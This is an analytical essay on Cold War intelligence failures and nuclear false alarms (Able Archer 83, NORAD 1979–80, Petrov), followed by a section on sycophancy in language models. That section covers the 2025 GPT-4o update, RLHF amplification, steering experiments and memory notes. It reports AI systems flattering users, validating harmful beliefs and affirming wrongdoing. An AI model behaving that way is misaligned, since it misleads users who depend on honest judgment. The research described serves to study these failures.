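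Analysts also treated missing information as reassuring. According to the board, they knew that some Soviet units had raised their readiness and apparently assumed that units they had no information about had not done so. Even the halt in flying had an innocent explanation, because it ran through a weekend and the 7 November holiday for the Russian Revolution. Perroots thought that holding the exercise so close to the holiday created a warning problem that could never be solved, and he suggested moving the exercise.

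The analysts inferred from the limited alert that Moscow did not expect an attack. They did not specify what a frightened Soviet command would have done instead. Some intelligence officials later told the board that a careful effort to prepare without raising tensions could have looked the same. In August the analysts attributed the appearance of high-level Warsaw Pact command posts to a one-time exercise, but the posts kept operating long after it ended.

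The analysts had some grounds for their position. Jones cites Fritz Ermarth, the May estimate's main author, who maintained that the CIA had enough Soviet "military cook books" to distinguish preparations for war from "just rattling their pots and pans". The board admitted that some of its own confidence came from information nobody had in 1984. Deep in its body, the May estimate conceded that the talk of war might reflect real worry. It also acknowledged that its analysts had been unable to examine in detail how the Soviets had assessed recent NATO exercises, but neither admission softened its headline judgment.

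### Confirming complacency

In June 1984 William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent President Reagan a memorandum that supported the opposite view, with "a rather stunning array of indicators" from the government's warning staff. Casey noted that Moscow had kept army trucks away from the harvest, extended soldiers' service and cut civilian production. He argued that a government that wanted only to frighten Western voters had cheaper ways to do it. Reagan called the events "really scary".

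Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. But he knew this from inside the White House, and the Politburo did not have that evidence. The board calls this error mirror-imaging, the assumption that adversaries think as we do. Soviet planners may have made the same mistake by expecting NATO to hide a first strike inside an exercise because their own doctrine prized surprise.

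The estimates thus supported many American officials' existing belief that nobody in Moscow could seriously expect an American attack. An advisor can confirm complacency as well as fear. By McFarlane's later account, Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways that "we could not let bother us" or pretending to be afraid, which deserved even less attention. If so, learning which was true would not have changed American policy. Reagan's diary suggests more concern. A week after the exercise, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack.

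The board mainly criticises a premise and does not accuse the analysts of writing to please anyone. The State Department did filter some information, however. When Britain's ambassador raised the alarm in early 1984, a department intelligence officer gave a senior colleague a sceptical account that the officer said was designed to "discourage the British". The department later obtained a version of the May estimate to share with NATO allies. According to Jones and colleagues, that version left out both Able Archer and the Soviet response.

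### The case that the danger was real

Jones and colleagues rely most on the board, whose staff had access to American intelligence files, read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 officials. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried. Its best argument is that Soviet commanders ordered many of the preparations in ways meant to escape American detection, whereas a bluff would have to be seen to work. Some American analysts answered that the Soviets had intended certain activities to be seen, but censors have removed the details that would show which ones.

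The National Security Archive adds evidence from the Soviet side. Eight days after the exercise, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment" for aggression. In February 1984, an article in a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff repeated the warning and analysed Able Archer by name. Viktor Yesin, then an officer in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that nuclear units went on combat alert and received news of the exercise every six or eight hours. He was confident that the chief of the General Staff had been in a protected command post at the climax of the exercise.

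### The case that war was never near

Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the story of a near-war comes mostly from Gordievsky. His recollections appeared in four books between 1988 and 1995, and later authors built on them. None of the documents Gordievsky smuggled out directly connects RYAN to the exercise. Like Colom Piella, Miles holds that RYAN was not yet operating in 1983, so it could hardly have warned of an attack. Miles also quotes a 2018 biography in which even Gordievsky treated the exercise as a sign of growing paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

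Miles notes that historians who have worked in the archives of former Warsaw Pact states find much less anxiety than those who use only Western records. Russian memoirs of the period, including those by people who would have handled a crisis, do not mention Able Archer. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran KGB foreign intelligence, thought the most dangerous episode of the decade was the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September. Miles adds that American officials' belief in Soviet fear does not prove that Soviet leaders were afraid, which is a fair objection to much of the evidence from Washington.

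### What the evidence supports

The story depends less on Gordievsky than Miles suggests. Perroots notes in his memorandum that Gordievsky knew nothing of the military alert, which American intelligence learned about from intercepts. The intercepts are therefore independent evidence of what air units did, although they cannot show what the Politburo believed.

The absence of Able Archer from the memoirs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Soviet officers generally knew the exercise as Autumn Forge, the name of the whole series. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior member of the General Staff, did not remember Able Archer but counted Autumn Forge and Reforger among NATO's "most dangerous" exercises. However, he also said he had felt no immediate threat of war. Andrian Danilevich, a military strategist, remembered frightening moments in 1983 but no sense in the General Staff that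 an attack was imminent, and he suspected the KGB of exaggerating. Yesin said his colleagues knew it was an exercise but could not completely rule out a strike.

These accounts fit a precautionary alert by officers who were uneasy but thought an attack unlikely, not a leadership about to launch. The National Security Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch, and Miles is persuasive on that point. He is less persuasive against the board's narrower claim that parts of the Soviet military were worried enough to make an ill-timed American move dangerous. The State Department's historians conclude in *Editorial Note* that the cause of the Soviet response "remains unclear".

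Much of the evidence that could settle the matter was still secret when these historians wrote. Censors had removed nearly all the intercepted communications from the board's report, and the US National Security Agency withheld all 81 documents it had identified on the subject. Britain had not released its own report, which expressed even less alarm, according to Miles, who cites a former British intelligence official. The KGB's archives in Moscow were closed to most scholars. Gordievsky says Moscow sent its stations a telegram on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases, but nobody had published it. The available Politburo minutes do not mention the exercise, but Andropov was gravely ill and made many decisions with colleagues at his hospital bedside.

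### Two weights for each interpretation

The board's criticism does not depend on who is right about 1983. It objected mainly to the analysts' having relied entirely on one answer in the 1984 estimates, and less to the answer itself. For questions of national survival, it wanted them to state each major interpretation in full and weigh both the probability that it was correct and the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it.

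The board offered three interpretations of Soviet behaviour: propaganda, rivalry and blame-shifting inside the Kremlin, or genuine fear of an American first strike. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Interpretation | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Factional struggle | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Genuine fear | 20% | 20 | 4.0 |

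Genuine fear is the least likely reading but deserves by far the most attention. This ranking does not depend on precise figures. If the probability of genuine fear is 20%, it ranks first as long as the harm of rejecting it is above 3. If the harm is 20, it ranks first until its probability falls below about 4%, assuming the other two readings keep their proportions. The board asked only for rough weights, such as "two to one". When probability and harm have separate numbers, an analyst does not need to inflate the probability to get a warning heard, or to leave out the unlikely reading.

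The method has a gap because the second weight leaves out the harm of wrongly accepting an interpretation. This mattered little for Washington. If the Americans had mistakenly believed that the Soviets were afraid, they might have changed an exercise or softened a speech, and the board thought such a mistake was unlikely to raise the risk of war. For Moscow, however, wrongly dismissing signs of an American attack would have been catastrophic, and so would wrongly believing them and striking first. A leader in that position also needs to know how much harm each possible response would do under each interpretation.

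The board stressed that it was not asking for rival teams of analysts or more dissenting opinions, so its proposal differs from assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view. Dissent already existed in 1984, when the government's chief warning officer objected to the draft of the August estimate. The rules did not allow the officer to comment in the text, and the objection went to the draft's author in a separate memorandum. The board also endorsed a proposal that every estimate list future events that would change its conclusions. It doubted that any reorganisation would achieve these changes, and thought that estimates would improve only if the policymakers who read them insisted.

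## The false alarms of 1979 and 1983: NORAD and Stanislav Petrov

Six weeks before Able Archer 83, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missiles flying toward the USSR. American displays had shown nonexistent Soviet attacks in November 1979 and June 1980. Each time, equipment produced the error regardless of what the officers on duty thought of the enemy, and they recognised it within minutes.

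### How the United States checked an alarm

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, had its warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the alarms, describes two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then tracked the missile, within minutes if a submarine had fired it and several minutes later if it came from the Soviet Union. Because the satellites detected heat and the radars detected solid objects, whatever misled a satellite was unlikely to mislead a radar.

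NORAD passed its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command center, a backup center in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. When a reading looked suspicious, officers at the four posts conferred by telephone. In 1979 they held 78 conferences about potentially threatening detections, about one every five days. If doubt persisted, they could call a threat assessment conference, which brought in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started some precautions. Nobody had ever convened the next level, a missile attack conference with the president.

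One alarm on 3 October 1979 reached the second level. At 4 a.m. the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. One of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have brought in Brzezinski and the defense secretary at that point. The officer held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

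### Six minutes on 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, NORAD was testing new warning software. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test simulated a third world war on an off-line backup system, using hundreds of artificial launch messages. Some of the test data reached the live system, which automatically passed the warning to the other command posts. The warning screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a 2020 posting by the National Security Archive.

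Harold Brown, the defense secretary, described the next few minutes to Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). At first NORAD's staff could not tell that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed inconsistencies, and NORAD's staff began to find them at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on the way. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, and less than six minutes after the first alarm the officers judged the attack false.

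The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a slightly different timeline, in which the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight to become confident that no attack was under way. On either timeline, the officers ruled out an attack by checking the sensors. Being able to see that the sensors were working helped, because a broken radar would also show no missiles.

By then some aircraft were in the air. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD launched ten fighters, and the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces "went on full alert", but Brown's memorandum states that commanders ordered no increased alert for any nuclear forces and activated no nuclear-armed aircraft. Brown had reason to reassure the president,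 but Carter's staff could have checked this specific claim.

The cause of the 1979 alarm was never as clear as newspapers suggested when they reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after a four-month investigation that tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained that Brown's memorandum was an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened, according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*. The officers on duty had recognised the alarm as false without knowing what caused it.

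Brown told Carter that such an incident could not recur, because nobody would again connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Test data entered the live system twice more within four months. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a radar computer treated a simulated target as real on 5 March, and an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly the next day. Staff recognised both errors at once. Everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice, as Brown had promised, but test data still reached the live system. NORAD had once asked for a separate test computer but had not got the money. After the November alarm, the Air Force set up a test facility outside the mountain for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

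Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the alarm had been "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that, according to reports, nobody had told the president or the defense secretary. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. American analysts later explained Soviet talk of war in 1984 in much the same way. Washington's reply called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable", but Brezhnev was apparently right that nobody had told the president, since Carter wrote on Brown's memorandum that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately".

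### The 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros in place of the missile counts. At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

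Officers said they disbelieved the numbers because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. SAC and the Pentagon received data from the satellites and from the radar that detected submarine missiles both directly and through NORAD. The false numbers appeared only on the line from NORAD. NORAD's staff could not have found the fault on their screens, because they had no display of what they were sending out.

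The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference even though every command post already considered the data false. According to Hart and Goldwater, the purpose was to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered precautions, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack. The incident lasted about half an hour.

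Three days later NORAD put its computers back in the same configuration to look for the fault, and the false warnings returned. SAC's crews started their engines again, even though everyone now had good reason to distrust the display. That afternoon Odom reported in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that the president's command plane had stayed put. NORAD then changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's numbers with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. They could have made this comparison on 3 June, but SAC's instructions had not required it before the crews moved.

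### Which alarm woke Brzezinski?

The most famous story about these alarms comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official who later ran the CIA. In Gates's telling, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that the Soviets had launched about 250 missiles, then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep, expecting everyone to be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

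The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The details fit June better. That alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and Odom noted afterwards that he had monitored the conference call and found it "eerie". The June displays showed 200 submarine missiles and then 2,020 land-based ones, which together come close to Gates's 2,200. The number reported in November was 1,400. Press reports in November also said the military had not considered the alert urgent enough to notify top officials. The Archive treated those reports as misleading because Brzezinski had received a call, but if the call came in June, they may have been correct.

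Gates ends the story with someone putting exercise tapes into the computer, a detail that belongs to the November alarm. The two events probably merged in someone's memory, perhaps along with Odom's 4 a.m. call that October. The evidence for the June date is good but circumstantial.

Whatever the date, Gates describes Brzezinski as already believing that the attack was real and that the United States had to hit back. Brzezinski still asked for confirmation before calling the president.

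### Petrov and the five missiles

Stanislav Petrov was a lieutenant colonel and software engineer who worked on the algorithms of Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system. Oko entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and Petrov regularly worked 12-hour shifts at its control centre to keep up with it. He was in command shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) places that night's false alarm in a period of high tension, with new American missiles due in Europe and the NATO exercise Able Archer approaching.

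Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, recounts that the system reported one American missile, then more, up to a total of five. The computer had classified sunlight glaring off high clouds as missile launches. The system's designers had taken pride in having computers, not people, assess such signals.

Petrov's job was to alert his superiors, and he could not launch anything himself. A serious alarm also went up the chain automatically, so he could not have suppressed it, but he could add his own judgment. He telephoned his superiors and told them that the alarm was false.

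Petrov's main reason for judging the alarm false was the number of missiles. He had been trained to expect hundreds in an American attack, so five made no sense as an opening strike. He also distrusted the satellite system, whose weaknesses he knew from working on it. According to accounts of the incident, including one in Physics Today, the ground radars also showed nothing.

Ground radars would not have detected real missiles until minutes after the satellites did. Before then, they would have shown nothing whether or not an attack had begun, so the lack of radar detections had a likelihood ratio close to 1. It became strong evidence against an attack only once the radars should have been able to detect missiles. To the extent that Petrov decided before that point, he was relying on his beliefs about American plans and Soviet software.

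### How much depended on Petrov

Soviet forces were supposed to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate with whatever survived, not launch on a satellite warning. In the 1980s the USSR was working toward the ability to launch during an attack, but it still meant to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory. The popular version of the Petrov story, in which he alone prevented a nuclear war, assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on the satellite warning.

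At least three more command centres stood between Petrov and a decision: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Officers at one of them would very probably have recognised the error, if only because the radars still showed nothing. If nobody had, the most drastic likely step was a preliminary command to ready the missile forces for retaliation.

Petrov probably did not save the world, but his decision still mattered. Nobody can know how his superiors would have treated a confirmed alarm in a year when the KGB was searching for signs of a surprise attack. A preliminary command would have brought the missile forces closer to launching. Petrov could not have known how much depended on him, and it took some courage to contradict the computer's warning.

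### What a second sensor is worth

The test data, the chip and the clouds would have produced the same displays whether or not the officers were afraid. The false alarms are therefore poor evidence about advisors that agree with their users, but good evidence about how people catch a wrong report.

Suppose a sensor detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. An alarm is 950 times as probable on the day of an attack as on an ordinary day. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an attack after an alarm also depends on the prior, which is how probable an attack was before the alarm. The table shows the probability of attack after the alarm, and after checking a second sensor that is just as good and fails independently.

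| Prior probability of attack that day | After the first alarm | If the second sensor is silent | If the second sensor also alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.05% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 32% | 99.99% |

On a quiet day, an alarm from this very good sensor leaves the probability of attack below 1%. If a leader already puts the chance of attack that day at 1 in 100, the same alarm raises it to 91%. A leader whose advisors have exaggerated the danger for months will therefore find a false alarm much more convincing, even if the sensor is as reliable as before.

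The second sensor would detect nothing in 5% of attacks and on 99.9% of ordinary days, so a lack of detection divides the odds of attack by about 20. The probability of attack falls from 91% to 32%, which is still frighteningly high. If a third independent sensor also detected nothing, the probability would fall to about 2%.

The same calculation can include Petrov's belief about the number of missiles. Suppose that only one attack in 50 would open with as few as five missiles, and that nine false alarms in ten would show that few. Seeing only five would then divide the odds of an attack by 45 and cut its probability from 91% to about 18%, before any radar evidence. If the radars still showed nothing when they should have detected missiles, the probability would fall to about 1%.

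Petrov did well partly because he had a belief about how an attack would look and let it count against the computer. His case therefore doesn't show that officers should set aside their prior beliefs and follow the instruments. But his belief could have been wrong. Soviet leaders feared a sudden strike on the leadership and its communications, which might have begun with a few missiles. If half of all attacks would start that way, seeing just five missiles would have lowered the 91% only to 84%, and the decision would have depended much more on the radars.

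### Several screens, one source

A second sensor is much less useful if it shares the first one's faults. In November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon all showed the same false attack. All three warnings came from one computer in Cheyenne Mountain, so an officer would have been badly mistaken to count them separately. The satellites and radars were useful because their data also reached people by routes that the test software had not affected.

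Even partial dependence between the sensors makes a second alarm much weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose half of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second. On the quiet day in the table, the probability of an attack after two alarms would then be less than 2%, instead of 90%. The leader would still see two sensors reporting missiles, and neither screen would show the shared fault.

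Knowing what each sensor should detect, and in what order, can help as much as having more sensors. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom describes a seven-minute conference about an alarm from PARCS, a radar that followed incoming missiles near the end of their flight. He noted that an attack was very unlikely "from the beginning", even before NORAD found the computer mistake, because real missiles would normally have set off other sensors first.

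An independent source can also seem to confirm a false alarm by coincidence. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise, and one appeared for a time to be heading toward the United States. If the chip had failed that day, officers checking the sensors would have found real launches. Their checks worked in fairly easy conditions. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been far more dangerous during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

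### People who could say they doubted it

Contradictory sensor data is useful only if someone can act on it. SAC's staff could telephone NORAD and ask what its sensors showed, and NORAD's commander had the authority to declare that no attack was under way. Petrov could tell his superiors that he thought the computer was wrong. None of them had to prove what had caused the alarm before doing so.

Hart and Goldwater wanted to protect this judgment by separating the people who decide whether an attack is happening from those who decide how to respond. The two decisions involve different considerations, and both would be made under enormous pressure. Everyone they questioned agreed, although the senators found little or no formal study of the idea. Separation would also make it harder for a commander who had already settled on a response to influence the assessment. It would not have helped much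 on 3 June, when SAC sent its crews to their bombers under its own rules before the assessment was complete.

Those rules had a reasonable purpose, since bombers on the ground might have had only minutes to escape. SAC could act on a weak warning because starting the engines was easy to reverse and the decision to attack remained several steps away. But the United States could not be sure how an alert would look from Moscow. When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, a defense official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

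Frequent false alarms also teach people to disbelieve warnings. After the November alarm, Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote of such alarms that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Hart and Goldwater asked, but could not answer, whether controllers who had become good at spotting bad data would recognise a real attack if stray data came just before it.

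## Why language models agree with their users

Unlike a faulty warning display, a language model can give different answers depending on what the user fears, because those fears are often in the text it is given. This tendency to agree with users is largely a by-product of how developers train models to be helpful. The best-documented example is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days in 2025.

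### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports. One user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another said that after an hour of conversation, the model insisted the user was a divine messenger. These reports don't show how common such replies were.

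OpenAI first trains a model like this on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". That wording implies that the pressure to agree existed before the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, gives the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

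Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Like Petrov, they suspected a fault they could not prove. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

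The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault. If people enjoy agreement, excessive agreement will look like an improvement in a trial that measures how much they like a model.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could react quickly partly because the flattery was blatant and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Subtler agreement with a few officials could go unnoticed for much longer. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

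### How a slight preference becomes a strong tendency

Preference training usually begins with people comparing two answers to the same prompt and choosing the better one. They can't judge every answer a model will write in training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. In the most common version, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the scores determine how likely a rater is to prefer answer A to answer B:

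probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 55% of the time. Those are odds of 11 to 9, and the reward model learns to score the agreeing answer about 0.2 higher. If training fully optimises the score minus the penalty for departing from the original model, it multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by 11/9 raised to a power that increases as the penalty weakens. A model that initially agreed 20% of the time would agree 23% of the time at a power of 1. At a power of 10 it would agree 65% of the time, so a slight preference among raters can produce a model that usually agrees.

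Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general condition. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) They compare the average reward of the starting model's answers that endorse the user's belief with that of its other answers. Training at first increases agreement if the endorsing answers score higher and reduces it if they score lower. In their computational experiments, such gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

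*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the first systematic evidence that raters prefer agreement. It found sycophancy in five AI assistants of the time across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants rated replies that agreed with them 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that disagreed.

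*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that the link to preference data is less simple. It re-examines three collections of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate, as when the user was right. This suggests that raters reward agreement in particular situations rather than everywhere. A reward model could still cause problems if it learned to favour agreement in general from raters who favoured it only when users were right.

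Preference training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results from 2023, when one study found sycophancy in models before preference training and another failed to reproduce this on OpenAI's models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They gave seven small models multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, each with a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B" that always named a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, and none chose it less than 46.6% of the time. Random guessing among four options would have produced 25%. Two of the seven models, OPT and Pythia, had no preference training. They may have only repeated an answer that had just appeared in the prompt, but a user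 would still get the same agreement.

### Where the user's opinion takes over

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises a long list of numbers representing the text so far. Wang and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to estimate, at each layer, which answer a model would give if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the first ten layers showed no clear preference. After that, the correct answer gained support if the user had not stated an opinion. If the user had stated one, the correct answer never established a strong lead, and the user's answer was ahead by about layer 19 of 32.

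To test for cause and effect, Wang and colleagues copied internal states between runs with and without the user's opinion. Copying the state from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced agreement by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47%. However, they copied the states at layer 32, the model's last, where changing the state comes close to changing the answer directly. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the layer-by-layer readings about where agreement begins.

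The wording of an opinion affected agreement more than the user's claimed expertise. Claiming to be a beginner or an expert changed the agreement rate by less than five percentage points in every model. Writing "I believe" instead of attributing the belief to someone else raised agreement by an average of 13.6%. Larger models may be better at taking account of a user's rank, so they might not treat a head of government like a beginner.

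Agreement and flattery are also separate behaviours. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. Their main tests used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so ignorance could not explain the false agreement. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal states when it occurred and subtracted the average when it did not. Researchers can add the resulting direction to the model's state to strengthen the behaviour, or subtract it to weaken the behaviour.

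In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false claims were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout. Steering the model along the false-agreement direction changed how often it agreed with false claims by 16.6 percentage points on average, and changed the other behaviours by at most about 1 point. A developer could therefore remove the gushing tone that made the GPT-4o update's sycophancy obvious, yet barely change how often the model agrees with false claims.

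### How often models take the user's side

The largest recent comparison with people is by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts about personal and social matters, used another language model to judge whether each reply affirmed the user's actions, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people. Stanford (2026) explains that this figure covers two of the three sets of prompts. On general requests for advice, the models' rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%, or about 87%. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster 51% of the time, compared with 0% for the community. The 49% therefore appears to be a gap in percentage points, because a 49% relative increase would put the models' rate on the general requests at only 58%.

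The models affirmed the user 47% of the time on the third set, which contained statements describing harmful or deceptive acts. These rates count only replies that clearly affirmed or clearly did not. The typical model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 general questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so the percentages exclude most of its answers. The human rate of zero on the Reddit posts follows from how Cheng and colleagues chose the posts.

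Some of this could be leniency, since a kind advisor may excuse almost anyone. But telling both parties to a quarrel that they are in the right is inconsistent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* summarises an earlier test in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases.

### What a model remembers about its user

An AI advisor that a leader consults for months will build up a record of that leader's opinions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of such a record with 38 American college students, who each asked a chatbot an average of 90 questions over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without the students' conversations or short profiles drawn from them. The profiles increased agreement by 45%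 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference to GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after made-up conversations unrelated to the user.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Recalling Too Well*. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception, and later asked the model a question that the misconception would lead it to answer wrongly. The model received either the full conversation or only notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly without any context but switched to the user's wrong answer when given the context. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

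| What the model received before the question | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (question repeated) | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On the moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes, and Kimi K2.5's reached 69.8%. Like a moral dilemma, a question about a rival's intentions calls for judgment and cannot be settled by a textbook. The low rates on science questions may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would handle a leader's fear of attack.

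The notes did more damage than the full conversation partly because of what they left out. Mem0 kept fewer than 50 words on average for each moral dilemma, recording the user's claims but not the assistant's objections. Its rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user and 42.1% when it had criticised the user's view. Zep kept more of the assistant's side, and criticism reduced its rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. Mem0's rate fell to 6.9% when the user had openly admitted the mistake.

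Software can report selectively when it saves notes from one conversation for the next. Suppose a president says on Monday that an attack is coming, and the advisor replies that the evidence points the other way. If the notes record only that the president expects an attack, the advisor will start Friday's conversation with no record of its own objection.

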